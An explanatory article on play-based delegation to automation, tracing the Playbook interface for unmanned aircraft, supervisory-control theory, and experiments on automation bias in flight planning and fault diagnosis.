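# Play-based delegation: from the Playbook interface to NASA flight operations and AI agents

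## What it means to call a play

In play-based delegation, a person directs automation by calling a task by name. Software works out the steps, and the person adds as much or as little detail as the situation allows. Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues developed the idea for unmanned aircraft around 2000. They took the word "play" from team sports, where a captain can direct a whole team with a word or two. NASA later added plays to ground stations and cockpit tools for airliners with fewer pilots.

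In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) had people watch a road with several unmanned aircraft in a simulator, by hand in some trials and with plays in others. By hand, the operator clicked and dragged waypoints on a map for each aircraft, then panned, tilted and zoomed each camera with a hand controller. With plays, the operator opened a menu and called "Route Recon" on the road. The software then drew a flight path around the road from the aircraft's current position and swept the cameras along the road. The operator could choose the aircraft or let the software choose.

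Carrying out such a short command takes a good deal of geometry. *Automated UAV Tasks for Search and Surveillance* (Kingston, Rasmussen and Humphrey, 2016) describes a comparable road-search task. A road on a detailed map can have more bends than an aircraft can follow, and more points than its autopilot can store. The software therefore removes points one at a time, always the one whose loss changes the line least, until a set number remain. It lays a flight path beside the simplified road so that the centre of the camera's view falls on the road at an acceptable angle, and it merges legs that overlap in tight turns. During the flight it aims the camera so that the share of the road already filmed matches the share of the path already flown. The operator supplies only the road, the viewing angle and the level of image detail, whereas someone planning by waypoints has to check all of this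 personally. According to Kingston's *Road surveillance using a team of small UAVs* (2009), automating routes and tracking lets operators study the pictures for odd behaviour.

### Plays, modes, macros, checklists and goals

A play is a named template for a task, with its subtasks, options and open parameters, that a person can call and automation can carry out. The name covers a range of acceptable behaviour. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a pilot who tells an unmanned wingman to "Reconnoiter" and names an area. The play requires the area but leaves route and speed open, so the pilot authorises any route and speed that still count as reconnoitring. A pilot who specifies nothing more has little control over how the aircraft does the job. A pilot who cares about the route can fix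 part of it in advance. This is called a stipulation, and the automation's plan must respect it.

Calling a play works only if both sides mean the same thing by its name. When a commander announces a ground attack mission, trained pilots know that it consists of a flight in, an attack and a flight out, and that someone still has to tell them the target. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that machines need an equivalent, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that person and software share. Miller and his colleagues called their interface Playbook. NASA's planning and scheduling tool for astronauts, described in *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning* (Zheng, Shelat and Marquez, 2023), is a different system with the same name.

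A play resembles an autopilot mode, which holds some quantity steady. Altitude hold, for example, keeps an aircraft at 3,000 feet until someone changes the setting, whether the aircraft is searching a road or flying home. But a play serves a task, and may use several modes in sequence and move a camera to complete it.

A macro replays a recorded sequence of commands. A macro for the road would fly yesterday's waypoints even if the aircraft started from the other side of town, whereas Route Recon computes its path when called. Miller and colleagues give an absurdly extreme example of a fixed script, a mission plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at a time specified to the hundredth of a second. Nobody can know that figure until a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs it, so the plan would be out of date before take-off.

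Checklists are closer to plays in content because they also break a procedure into steps. But a person performs or confirms each item on a checklist. When someone calls a play, the automation performs the steps, and it needs enough information about them to fill in what the person left out.

A play is hardest to distinguish from a bare goal, and the distinction matters most when things go wrong. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) illustrates the difference with American football. In a "Hail Mary", several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Many variations would qualify, but a running play would not, even if it gained as much ground, because the name specifies a kind of method as well as a purpose. The captain can narrow the method further by telling four players which patterns to run, or can adapt it into a new play by having the team line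 up for the Hail Mary, fake the pass and run.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* (2005) sorts the instructions a supervisor can give into five kinds, each of which places a different duty on the recipient. The examples here are adapted from that paper.

| Instruction | Example | What the automation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Destroy this airfield | Bring about that state by any available means, or report that it cannot |
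| Plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Prohibition | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid the action or state, or report that it cannot |
| Stipulation | Use this rendezvous point | Include it in the plan, or report that it cannot |
| Policy | Put urgent messages first when bandwidth is short | Choose whatever scores best under the stated priorities |

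A play is mostly a plan with stipulations attached. Software that follows the plan for an airfield-denial mission has done what the person asked, even if the airfield remains usable. Software given only the goal would have failed in that case, but it would also have been free to try methods the person would never have chosen. Calling a play removes some of the machine's freedom to improvise and makes its behaviour easier to predict.

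Calling a play makes behaviour easier to predict, but not fully predictable. Miller points out that no captain tells players not to shoot their opponents, because the rules of football and of society already forbid it. He calls this layer of unspoken rules a "backplane". Machines have few such rules, and designers have to build in each one. For example, a drone may return to a set point when it loses its control signal, or raise an alert when fuel runs low. A machine can therefore carry out a play as defined and still surprise the person who called it.

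### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers called this kind of relationship supervisory control long before anyone proposed plays. The supervisor sets up, monitors and occasionally adjusts a process that a computer otherwise controls. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that the term comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the manager. The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. Plays mainly change the instruction step, though a clear instruction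 also gives the supervisor something to check the computer's actions against.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of how much a computer should do. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts on its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. At level 7 it acts first and always reports afterwards. At level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only if it judges a report worthwhile. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. In the road example, the software at level 5 proposes sending the second aircraft and waits for approval, while at level 7 it sends the aircraft and then tells the operator.

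A single number doesn't show which part of the work the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide the work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. In the road example, the first stage, acquiring information, means getting the road on camera. The second, analysing the information, means working out that a parked truck was not there an hour ago. The third is deciding which aircraft should take a closer look, and the fourth is flying it there. Route Recon automates the camera work, the choice of path and the flying, and leaves the operator to analyse the picture.

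Plays can also mix levels within one task. Another play in Fern and colleagues' simulator, "Prosecute Target", locked the cameras onto a vehicle and put a laser and a weapon on standby. The operator still had to switch on the laser and fire the weapon.

Critics of such scales object that they assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports this objection alongside a reply from two researchers, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, that levels can change from moment to moment and that the scales give a precise meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous". Delegation is consistent with the reply, because the person who calls a play, with few stipulations or many, chooses the division of labour anew each time. This makes delegation a form of adaptable automation.

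### Workload and situation awareness

Two measures recur in nearly every experiment on plays. Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a trial the participant rates six things, usually on a scale from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version the participant also goes through all 15 possible pairs of these and picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins is its weight, and the overall score is

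score = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

If an operator steering three aircraft by hand rates mental demand at 80 and chooses it over each of the other five factors, it adds 80 × 5 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to the score. Many studies skip the weights and average the six ratings. Both methods rely on the operator's memory of the whole trial, so half a minute of overload in an otherwise quiet mission may barely affect the score.

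Situation awareness, in Endsley's widely used definition, means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An operator might notice that one drone's fuel is low, realise that it will soon have to leave the road, and foresee a gap in coverage ten minutes from now. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions about the situation.

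Low workload and good awareness do not always go together. An operator with nothing to do may report low workload and not know where the aircraft are.

### Between hand control and full automation

In 2002, Miller and colleagues reported that the military drones then flying over Afghanistan were said to need four or five controllers each, all fully occupied with low-level control of the aircraft, its sensors and its other systems. The American defence research agency DARPA wanted one person to be in charge of five or more combat drones. Joystick control could not make this possible, because steering several vehicles at once exceeds what one person can attend to. Interfaces have improved since, but attention is still a limit. Fern and colleagues cite trials in which operators with two to four aircraft struggled to follow three or more sources of information and left some of their aircraft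 underused.

The alternative was to automate the whole job and have the person watch, but this can leave the person what researchers call "out of the loop." The National Academies trace the problem to three causes: people are poor at monitoring and may trust a system too much, the system often gives them little information about what it is doing, and people who take no active part become less engaged. Lisanne Bainbridge had described a related irony in 1983: more advanced automation makes the remaining human contribution more important, while giving the person less practice at it. Later researchers named a similar pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves results while everything works, but can make them worse when the automation fails.

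The older practice was to give each task entirely to the person or entirely to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The National Academies concluded from later research that intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to solve the problem.

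Plays were an attempt at a different middle ground, in which the automation could do a great deal as long as the person had chosen the task, knew roughly what calling it allowed the automation to do, and could step in with more detail. The argument that plays reduce workload is fairly direct, since calling Route Recon takes a few clicks, while steering an aircraft and its camera takes constant attention. There is less support for the claim that they improve situation awareness. In 2022 the National Academies still listed this effect of Playbook control as a research gap, and warned that a person who has queued several tasks for the automation may be less likely to notice when one needs help.

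## Decision aids that failed outside their designed cases, 1987 to 1997

An operator who calls a play relies on a method that someone worked out in advance for situations they could foresee. The expert systems of the 1980s, which encoded specialists' rules for jobs such as diagnosing faults, had the same limitation. They tended to perform well in the cases their designers had in mind and badly outside them, a weakness researchers call brittleness. Researchers working on plays later used the term "non-optimal play environment" for situations where no play exists or the available plays fit poorly.

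Designers knew they could not foresee everything. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports that their usual safeguard was to keep a person "in the loop" to make the final decision. This works only if the person notices when the computer's advice is poor. Studies from 1987 onwards showed that this depends partly on the role the system gives the person and on when it presents its advice.

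### Technicians and a fault-finding system

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians using an expert system to look for faults in electromechanical equipment. The system ran the diagnosis and chose each test. The technician performed the test and entered the result, in effect gathering data for the machine.

This arrangement could break down when a technician misunderstood an instruction or entered a wrong reading, or when a fault did not behave as the rules assumed. The system could not detect these problems, so it kept requesting tests that made sense only if the earlier information was right. Technicians who formed their own ideas about the fault could recognise that a line of testing was unproductive and work around it, while those who only followed instructions continued with it. Roth and colleagues concluded that the passive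 role made the technician and the machine perform worse together.

The active technicians may also have been more skilled, so the study could not show how much of the difference came from their role. Measuring that would require randomly assigning people to do more or less of the work.

### Three versions of a flight planner

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) ran such an experiment with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot spent about three hours with a planning tool, half of it in training, and then worked through four cases in which an aircraft already in flight had bad weather ahead. The pilots thought aloud, so the researchers could follow their reasoning as well as their choices.

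The tool showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. A second screen listed the fuel, time and distance for up to four alternative routes. The researchers built three versions and assigned ten pilots to each:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times.
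- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set a destination and the worst turbulence and rain he would accept, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these functions, but the computer also proposed a route as soon as the case began. It looked for a route to the original destination with no turbulence and no rain.

All three groups could open the same weather displays and draw a route by hand. Their versions differed only in how much of the planning the computer could do and when it offered a result.

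In the first two cases, the computer's suggestions were sound. The first case was a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, with a line of thunderstorms in the way. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. In each of the two groups that received computer suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten in the sketching group chose that route, and six stayed farther north in case the forecast was wrong. Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable.

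In the second case, between Oakland and Joliet, sketching by hand put pilots at a disadvantage. The gap to the south looked easier but had headwinds, while there were tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind display. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the constraints group went north.

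### The case with a poor recommendation

The researchers chose the third case because the computer would get it wrong. The flight was going from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and thunderstorms were scattered across a wide area. Some rose to 43,000 feet, well above the aircraft's ceiling of 33,000. With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. The software did not account for the chance that the forecast was wrong. Summer storms in Texas are known to be changeable, and these two could have grown together with the aircraft between them. A western route was safer, but the computer proposed it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

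One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment, describe this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the groups were small. Fisher's exact test gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least this large between the sketching and automatic groups even if the choice of design had no effect. The evidence from the first case is stronger because the differences in final routes were statistically significant, and the pilots' comments linked those differences to how much they had considered that the forecast might be wrong.

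The fourth case, a single storm near Dallas on a flight to New Orleans, showed no clear effect of the tool's version. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the computer's northern route, as did five in each of the other groups. Layton and colleagues suggest that the version mattered less because pilots had far fewer plausible routes.

Smith, McCoy and Layton's 1997 paper combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and track flights. The dispatchers had done an identical experiment, described in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. In both professions, a recommendation that came early in people's thinking could affect how they assessed the situation and judged the alternatives.

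### Why an early recommendation changes what people examine

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they had not simply trusted the computer and stopped thinking. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one direction in each case.

| Case | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
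|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, and look at what each version led pilots to do.

In the first case, pilots in the sketching group had to build the route leg by leg. At one navigation point they had to decide whether to keep north of the storm or turn towards the destination. They zoomed in on the map, which showed that the direct leg passed close to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north. Of the 20 pilots in the other two groups, 18 looked at a finished route on the national map and decided that it was acceptable. They had the same information available, but their task did not require them to look closely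 at that turn.

Pilots can also treat a computer's suggestion as the default. One pilot in the automatic group began the third case by comparing the fuel and time of the suggested eastern route with those of the original route, before looking at any weather. He then drew a western route, rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast on its last third, and took the computer's route because it was the one left. Afterwards he said he would prefer to go west. Several pilots in the group likewise ruled out the western route because of a single drawback and did not check whether the storms might shift and endanger the eastern route. A pilot in the constraints group also found turbulence on a western route, but he raised the planned altitude on that leg to avoid it and eventually flew west.

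The researchers had made a similar oversight. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised that this would matter in the first case. They concluded that designers need to work through specific scenarios in detail and test the tool with users, because a general prediction does not show where a design will cause trouble.

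### Automation complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It typically arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means giving an automated aid's output too much weight in a decision, at the expense of other available information. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report on research for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

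In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students did simulated flight tasks: they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student followed none of these instructions, and 23% followed all six.

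Students estimated on average that the aid announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still failed to check it, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors. Students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. A higher average alongside these errors fits the lumberjack effect, and someone who looked only at the average would miss the harm.

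The participants were students in a simple simulation, but experience does not seem to solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias, which also affected people working in teams. The review traces both to people's limited attention, which they have a reason to direct elsewhere when an aid works.

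These findings weaken the case for relying on a human check alone. The same issue arises in rules for current AI systems. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* points out that the American NIST risk framework and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act call for human oversight but do not examine how the AI shapes its overseers' decisions.

### Making a plan or receiving one

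One design lesson is that people who produce or help shape a plan may be more likely to notice when it fits badly than people who receive it finished. The first flight-planning case supports this most clearly, because drawing the route made pilots consider an uncertainty that others did not. The behavior of the active technicians in Roth and colleagues' study also supports it. The third case is consistent with it, but the counts are too small to settle the question. Skitka's experiment shows that an aid can reduce vigilance, but it does not test the lesson directly because nobody in it made a plan.

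Layton and colleagues conclude that "avoid excessive automation" is too simple a rule, because people who do more of the work themselves also make mistakes. In the second case, pilots who drew their own routes did worse. In the third, one of them went around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the reasonable western route needed. Another drew the dangerous eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. He chose one leg at a time, always avoiding the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. In the debriefing he, too, said that west was clearly better.

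The constraints version is the closest of the three to calling a play. The pilot states what he wants and what he will not accept, and the software works out the route. Shaping the plan in this way does not seem to have been enough to keep pilots alert. In the first case, the constraints group resembled the automatic group more than the sketching group. Nine of its ten pilots took the computer's route, and none worked out an alternative to the south. In the third case, three pilots in the constraints group took the poor route, and the group compared directions less often than either of the others. Working through the details at the point where the plan could go wrong seems to have helped, and setting general limits did not require that. A stipulation, such as a particular waypoint, might require it, but only if the operator chooses to add one and picks the right place.

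Doing all the detailed work by hand would give up most of the benefit of automation. One pilot praised the planner because using it was "like delegating responsibility". Layton and colleagues wanted to keep that benefit while giving the user a reason to examine the data. They suggested that the computer find the best route in each direction, such as north and south of a storm, and let the user choose. NASA's later divert planner, which ranks alternative airports, also offers more than one option. Layton and colleagues' other suggestion was to warn the user when a route passed close to a developing storm. Their experiment did not test either idea, and they saw a risk in both. A user might consider only the options on the screen and miss a better one the computer had not found, or fail to notice that one of them was poor.

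## The Playbook design, 1999 to 2005

Playbook's designers knew the research on flight planners. In *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System* (2002), Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues cite Smith, McCoy and Layton's paper on brittleness when they warn against leaving people to watch automation passively. With Playbook, a person could specify any part of a plan in detail and have software complete the rest.

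Early papers called this a "tasking" interface. Miller and Robert Goldman used the term in a 1997 conference paper subtitled "Associates that know who's the boss". *A High-Level "Tasking" Interface for Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Miller, Pelican and Goldman, 1999) applied it to unmanned combat aircraft. By 2000 the group had described prototypes for teams of such aircraft and for mobile robots.

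The 2002 paper by Miller and colleagues explains the design in detail. A grant from the aerospace company Honeywell paid for the original concept and the paper's prototype, which built on Honeywell's earlier simulations of several unmanned F-16s. DARPA then funded further work under the Mixed Initiative Control of Automata (MICA) programme.

### Requirements taken from delegation between people

People have long relied on others to act for them out of sight or out of contact. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* draws six requirements from this experience:

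- The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome and keeps the authority to match.
- The supervisor can give instructions in detail or in outline.
- The subordinate knows the work well enough to fill in what an outline leaves out.
- The supervisor knows what the subordinate cannot do, and either avoids asking for it or gives closer instructions and oversight.
- Both share a language for tasks, goals and constraints that is easy to use and suits the time available.
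- Each instruction marks out what the subordinate may decide alone.

The more a subordinate is allowed to decide alone, the more work the supervisor saves. The supervisor can still ask the subordinate to check back before using a particular aircraft, for example, but each check takes the supervisor's time.

Miller and colleagues needed a vocabulary that person and software could share, software with enough knowledge to make sensible choices within an instruction, and an interface for giving and reviewing tasks quickly. These do not by themselves give the supervisor an accurate picture of the software's limits. Playbook could help by reporting that it could not carry out a request, but only when the software could detect the problem.

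### The shared task model

The shared vocabulary took the form of a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks, the shared task model. Human-factors specialists usually analyse the tasks that people perform. This model instead describes what the vehicles can do, because the person uses it to command them. Miller and colleagues illustrate it with a small hypothetical model for unmanned combat aircraft, which includes these tasks:

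- **Perform Mission:** Combat Air Patrol, Air Attack or Ground Attack.
- **Ground Attack:** Ingress (the flight in), Target Attack and Egress (the flight out), with Defense Suppression as an option.
- **Ingress:** Take Off, then Assemble if wanted, then Fly to Objective and Prepare for Split.
- **Defense Suppression:** Artillery Support, Decoy or Auxiliary Attack.

Some of these tasks are alternative methods, so a plan that includes suppressing defences must use artillery, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. Ordering constraints determine which tasks come first, so an aircraft must take off before it does anything else. Optional branches let a plan skip a task. For example, the aircraft need not assemble into a group, but if they do, they must do it before flying to the objective.

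These rules define the "Ground Attack" play. Every version includes the attack itself, but the aircraft can assemble or not, and they can leave the defences alone or suppress them in one of three ways. This gives eight versions, not counting different choices of route, aircraft and time. Calling the play authorises any of the eight, and asking for a decoy narrows them to two.

Before a mission, each task in the model is a template with blanks, such as the location in "Fly to Objective". The person and the planner make a plan by choosing tasks and filling in enough blanks for the control software to do the rest. How much they must fill in depends on the software. Some route planners have to be given waypoints, but a more capable one can start from little more than a play and a target. According to Miller and colleagues, the only fully specified plans in practice are records of missions already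 flown.

Designers can also reserve a decision for the user. Miller and colleagues often required the user to name the target, even when planning software might have been able to choose one.

### The lowest tasks in the hierarchy

Playbook's task hierarchy has separate lowest levels for the person and the automation. A "human primitive task" is the lowest-level task that a person can, or would want to, command. An "automation primitive task" is the lowest-level task that the automation has to reason about to make something happen.

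An operator might need to command a particular aircraft speed or tilt in one application, while "Move to Position" might be detailed enough in another. Either way, the automation has to control the flaps, trim tabs and fuel injectors.

The lowest-level tasks a person can command are usually higher in the hierarchy than the lowest-level tasks the automation performs, though the two levels can be the same. Miller and colleagues note that separating them may help keep the aircraft's control stable. The separation also limits what an operator can correct. If the lowest available command is "Move to Position", an operator who dislikes the way an aircraft is turning can only send it to a different position.

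### How an instruction reaches the aircraft

Playbook itself consists of a user interface and a planner, which communicate through the task model. Two other pieces of software carry out the plan. An instruction passes through the whole system as follows:

1. In the user interface, the operator chooses tasks and supplies details such as the target.
2. The shared task model gives those choices a definite meaning. A click on the map becomes the target of a particular attack, for instance, and not just a pair of coordinates.
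3. The planner, called the Mission Analysis Component, checks whether the instruction is feasible and works out the missing steps. It can use specialised tools such as a route planner.
4. Event-handling software receives the finished plan and adjusts it from moment to moment during the flight.
5. Control algorithms operate the aircraft and its sensors.

The planner uses hierarchical task network planning. It replaces a task that the control software cannot execute directly with subtasks that the model lists as one way of doing it, and repeats this until it reaches tasks that the event-handling software can accept. It also tracks deadlines and limited resources, such as fuel and aircraft, and uses constraint propagation to work out what each choice rules out elsewhere in the plan.

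Suppose, to use invented figures, that the aircraft can fly 900 kilometres on their fuel and the route to the target and back is 850 kilometres. If the user then stipulates a waypoint that adds 100 kilometres, no plan can include both the waypoint and the target. The planner must report the conflict rather than silently drop either one, and the user decides what to give up.

The planner can also check a plan while the user is building it and grey out menu options that earlier choices have made impossible. When asked to complete a plan, it selects the version that scores best on its criteria for using resources. The interface displays these decisions, and the user can retract earlier choices.

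Miller and colleagues' diagram of the system labels the planner's output "provably correct plans", but in the text they write more cautiously that a plan will be feasible within the planner's "constraint knowledge". Such a proof covers only what the model contains. The flight planner that sent pilots between two Texas storms could not represent the chance that the forecast was wrong. A Playbook model with the same gap could produce a plan that met every constraint and was still dangerous. The planner is also limited to the methods in its model, so it can choose among three ways to suppress air defences but cannot invent another.

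### Planning an airfield-denial mission

The prototype was a ground-based tool for planning missions. Miller and colleagues started with planning on the ground because planning in flight would have demanded more of the user, the simulation and the interface. The upper half of the screen showed the plan so far. The lower half held a list of available aircraft, a space for the aircraft in use and a terrain map, with a row of buttons underneath.

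The opening screen offered three top-level plays: "Interdiction", "Airfield Denial" and "Suppress Enemy Air Defenses". A user who wanted to stop an enemy from using an airfield would click on "Airfield Denial". A menu then let the user hand the task to the planner or develop it further, and listed the optional subtasks that were feasible at that point. The task model already contained the flight in, the attack and the flight out, so the user did not have to explain that the mission needed them. It also allowed for suppressing air defences before or during the attack.

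The user must then supply four items:

- a target
- a home base
- a staging point
- a rendezvous point

When the user selects one of these in the menu, the map becomes active and the user clicks on the place.

The user can now press "Finish Plan". The planner chooses the aircraft if the user has not done so, fills in the remaining subtasks and produces a plan that the rest of the system can execute. If it cannot find a plan, it reports the problem, for example that the aircraft lacks the fuel to reach the target. The "Show Schedule" button displays a timeline of what each aircraft will do.

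A workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections, presumably the play and its four required items. Miller and colleagues called this an extreme case and thought a better planner could reduce the number further. But fewer selections do not necessarily mean faster decisions, because the user still has to know which airfield to attack and where the aircraft can safely meet.

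A user who wants more control can open the Ingress task, which the prototype shows as a blank template with no default way of flying in. The user can choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out, restrict their altitude on take-off, add waypoints, and pick particular aircraft by moving them out of the available list. Each menu offers options that suit that level of the plan. The user can continue down to the lowest-level task a person can command, or stop earlier and press "Finish Plan". Users might stop early because they trust the planner, the mission needs no special care, or they have run out of time.

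Different users would probably work at different levels. A lieutenant colonel in charge of many aircraft might give only broad instructions, while a captain with a few might review every step. Miller and colleagues compare planning at a desk to preparing plays in the locker room, and calling a play in flight to calling one on the court, where a player has time to say little more than the play's name.

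The flight-planning experiment suggests a weakness in letting Playbook complete a plan from a few selections. Pilots who drew their own routes noticed a risky turn because they had to decide what to do there. Playbook lets users examine any part of a plan but does not require it. A user who presses "Finish Plan" after five selections receives a finished plan to judge, much as pilots in the automatic group did. Playbook submitted its plan for approval either before or while carrying it out (Miller, 2005, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*). If the aircraft are already following the plan, the user has even less time to find a flaw.

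Users also could not define a new top-level play in the prototype. The designers intended to let them build one from existing tasks or from scratch, but had not implemented this. Someone who needed a fourth type of mission would have had to adapt one of the three plays or plan the mission without Playbook.

Even a suitable play could include steps that didn't fit the situation. The template for flying in began with take-off, which an aircraft already circling in a holding pattern does not need. *Delegation Architectures* lists this among the problems to solve before people could use Playbook during a mission. The software would have to recognise that take-off was complete or unnecessary. The planner would also have to keep checking the plan after launch, since headwinds, equipment failures or enemy action could make it unworkable.

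### The five forms of delegation in the prototypes

The airfield prototype accepted plans and stipulations, two of the five forms of delegation in *Delegation Architectures*. Choosing "Airfield Denial" gave the planner a plan to follow, and each of the four points on the map was a stipulation.

The prototype could not accept "put this airfield out of use" as a goal, because its task model contained only actions and left their purposes implicit. Miller suggested a model that alternates between goals and the plans that achieve them.

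Supporting prohibitions required a smaller change. The interface would need a way to enter them, and the planner would have to avoid anything prohibited. The 2002 paper had already listed the ability to prohibit tasks and resources as an interface requirement, but the prototype still lacked it.

Miller and his colleagues built policies into a separate system, which allocated communications bandwidth on a battlefield according to commanders' priorities. A commander might give weather requests an importance of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if they belonged to a reconnaissance task and went from a particular satellite to a particular division. The system compared each request with the rules, usually starting with the most specific, and used the first one that fit. The reconnaissance request would therefore get 0.8, even though it also fit the general rule.

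Commanders further up can adjust the result. In one example, a request starts with an importance of 0.9. The next commander up rates it 0.5 and has chosen to override subordinates, so it drops to 0.5. The commander above that rates it 0.7 and has chosen to average the two values, so the final importance is 0.6. The system can also give partial credit for meeting a request imperfectly, such as with older or less detailed information than the requester wanted.

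Policies can cover situations that no play fits, because a commander can rank outcomes without knowing how they will be achieved. Miller wanted a complete delegation system to keep policies for unexpected and unfamiliar circumstances. He thought combining policies with Playbook would be fairly easy, but nobody had done it. A policy doesn't supply a method, so the software would still need another way to find a course of action.

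### Supervising up to thirty aircraft

In the DARPA programme, the designers had to help one person supervise many aircraft, up to thirty according to Whitlow and colleagues. No one could follow everything, because there were dozens of readings that could change thousands of times during a mission. Whitlow and colleagues therefore aimed to give the supervisor only as much information as the job required.

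They proposed using the task model to decide what to display. A person who delegates a task no longer needs to see every detail of how the automation performs it, but still needs to know whether the task is progressing and whether it has succeeded. Supervisors could also set their own alerts, such as a warning when any aircraft runs low on fuel before completing its objective. While planning the mission, they could mark points where they expected to make a decision, so that they would be ready.

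Whitlow and colleagues considered some brittleness inevitable. Designers often know that a factor matters but cannot collect data on it. The researchers proposed including such factors in the model anyway. With each recommendation, the system could list the relevant factors it had not accounted for, and the person could consider them. In the Texas case, such a list might have reminded pilots that the planner did not account for forecast error. But the list could include only the omissions that designers knew about, and people might stop reading it if it rarely changed.

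The proposed system also departed from the principle that the person decides how much to delegate. If something happened too quickly for a person to respond, the automation would act first and inform the supervisor afterwards. Researchers call automation "adaptive" when it changes its own share of the work in this way. Whitlow and colleagues presented the system as a vision, with many of its parts still under development.

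In 2003, DARPA also awarded Geneva Aerospace about $1.4 million for the second phase of *A Playbook Approach to Variable Autonomy Control of OAV Groups*. The company planned to connect Playbook to its existing flight-control software so that one person with minimal training could direct groups of drones in cities, even when interrupted by other duties.

By 2005 the planner had been renamed the Planning and Analysis Component. Miller was now illustrating the design with a simpler play, "Overfly", which sends an aircraft to photograph a target. An operator can call the whole play and let the software find an aircraft, plan its route and take the pictures. In principle, the operator can instead command "Achieve Airborne" and then "Fly to Target", or direct the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. Miller proposed extending the design so that a person could also choose how much authority and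 which resources to hand over with a task.

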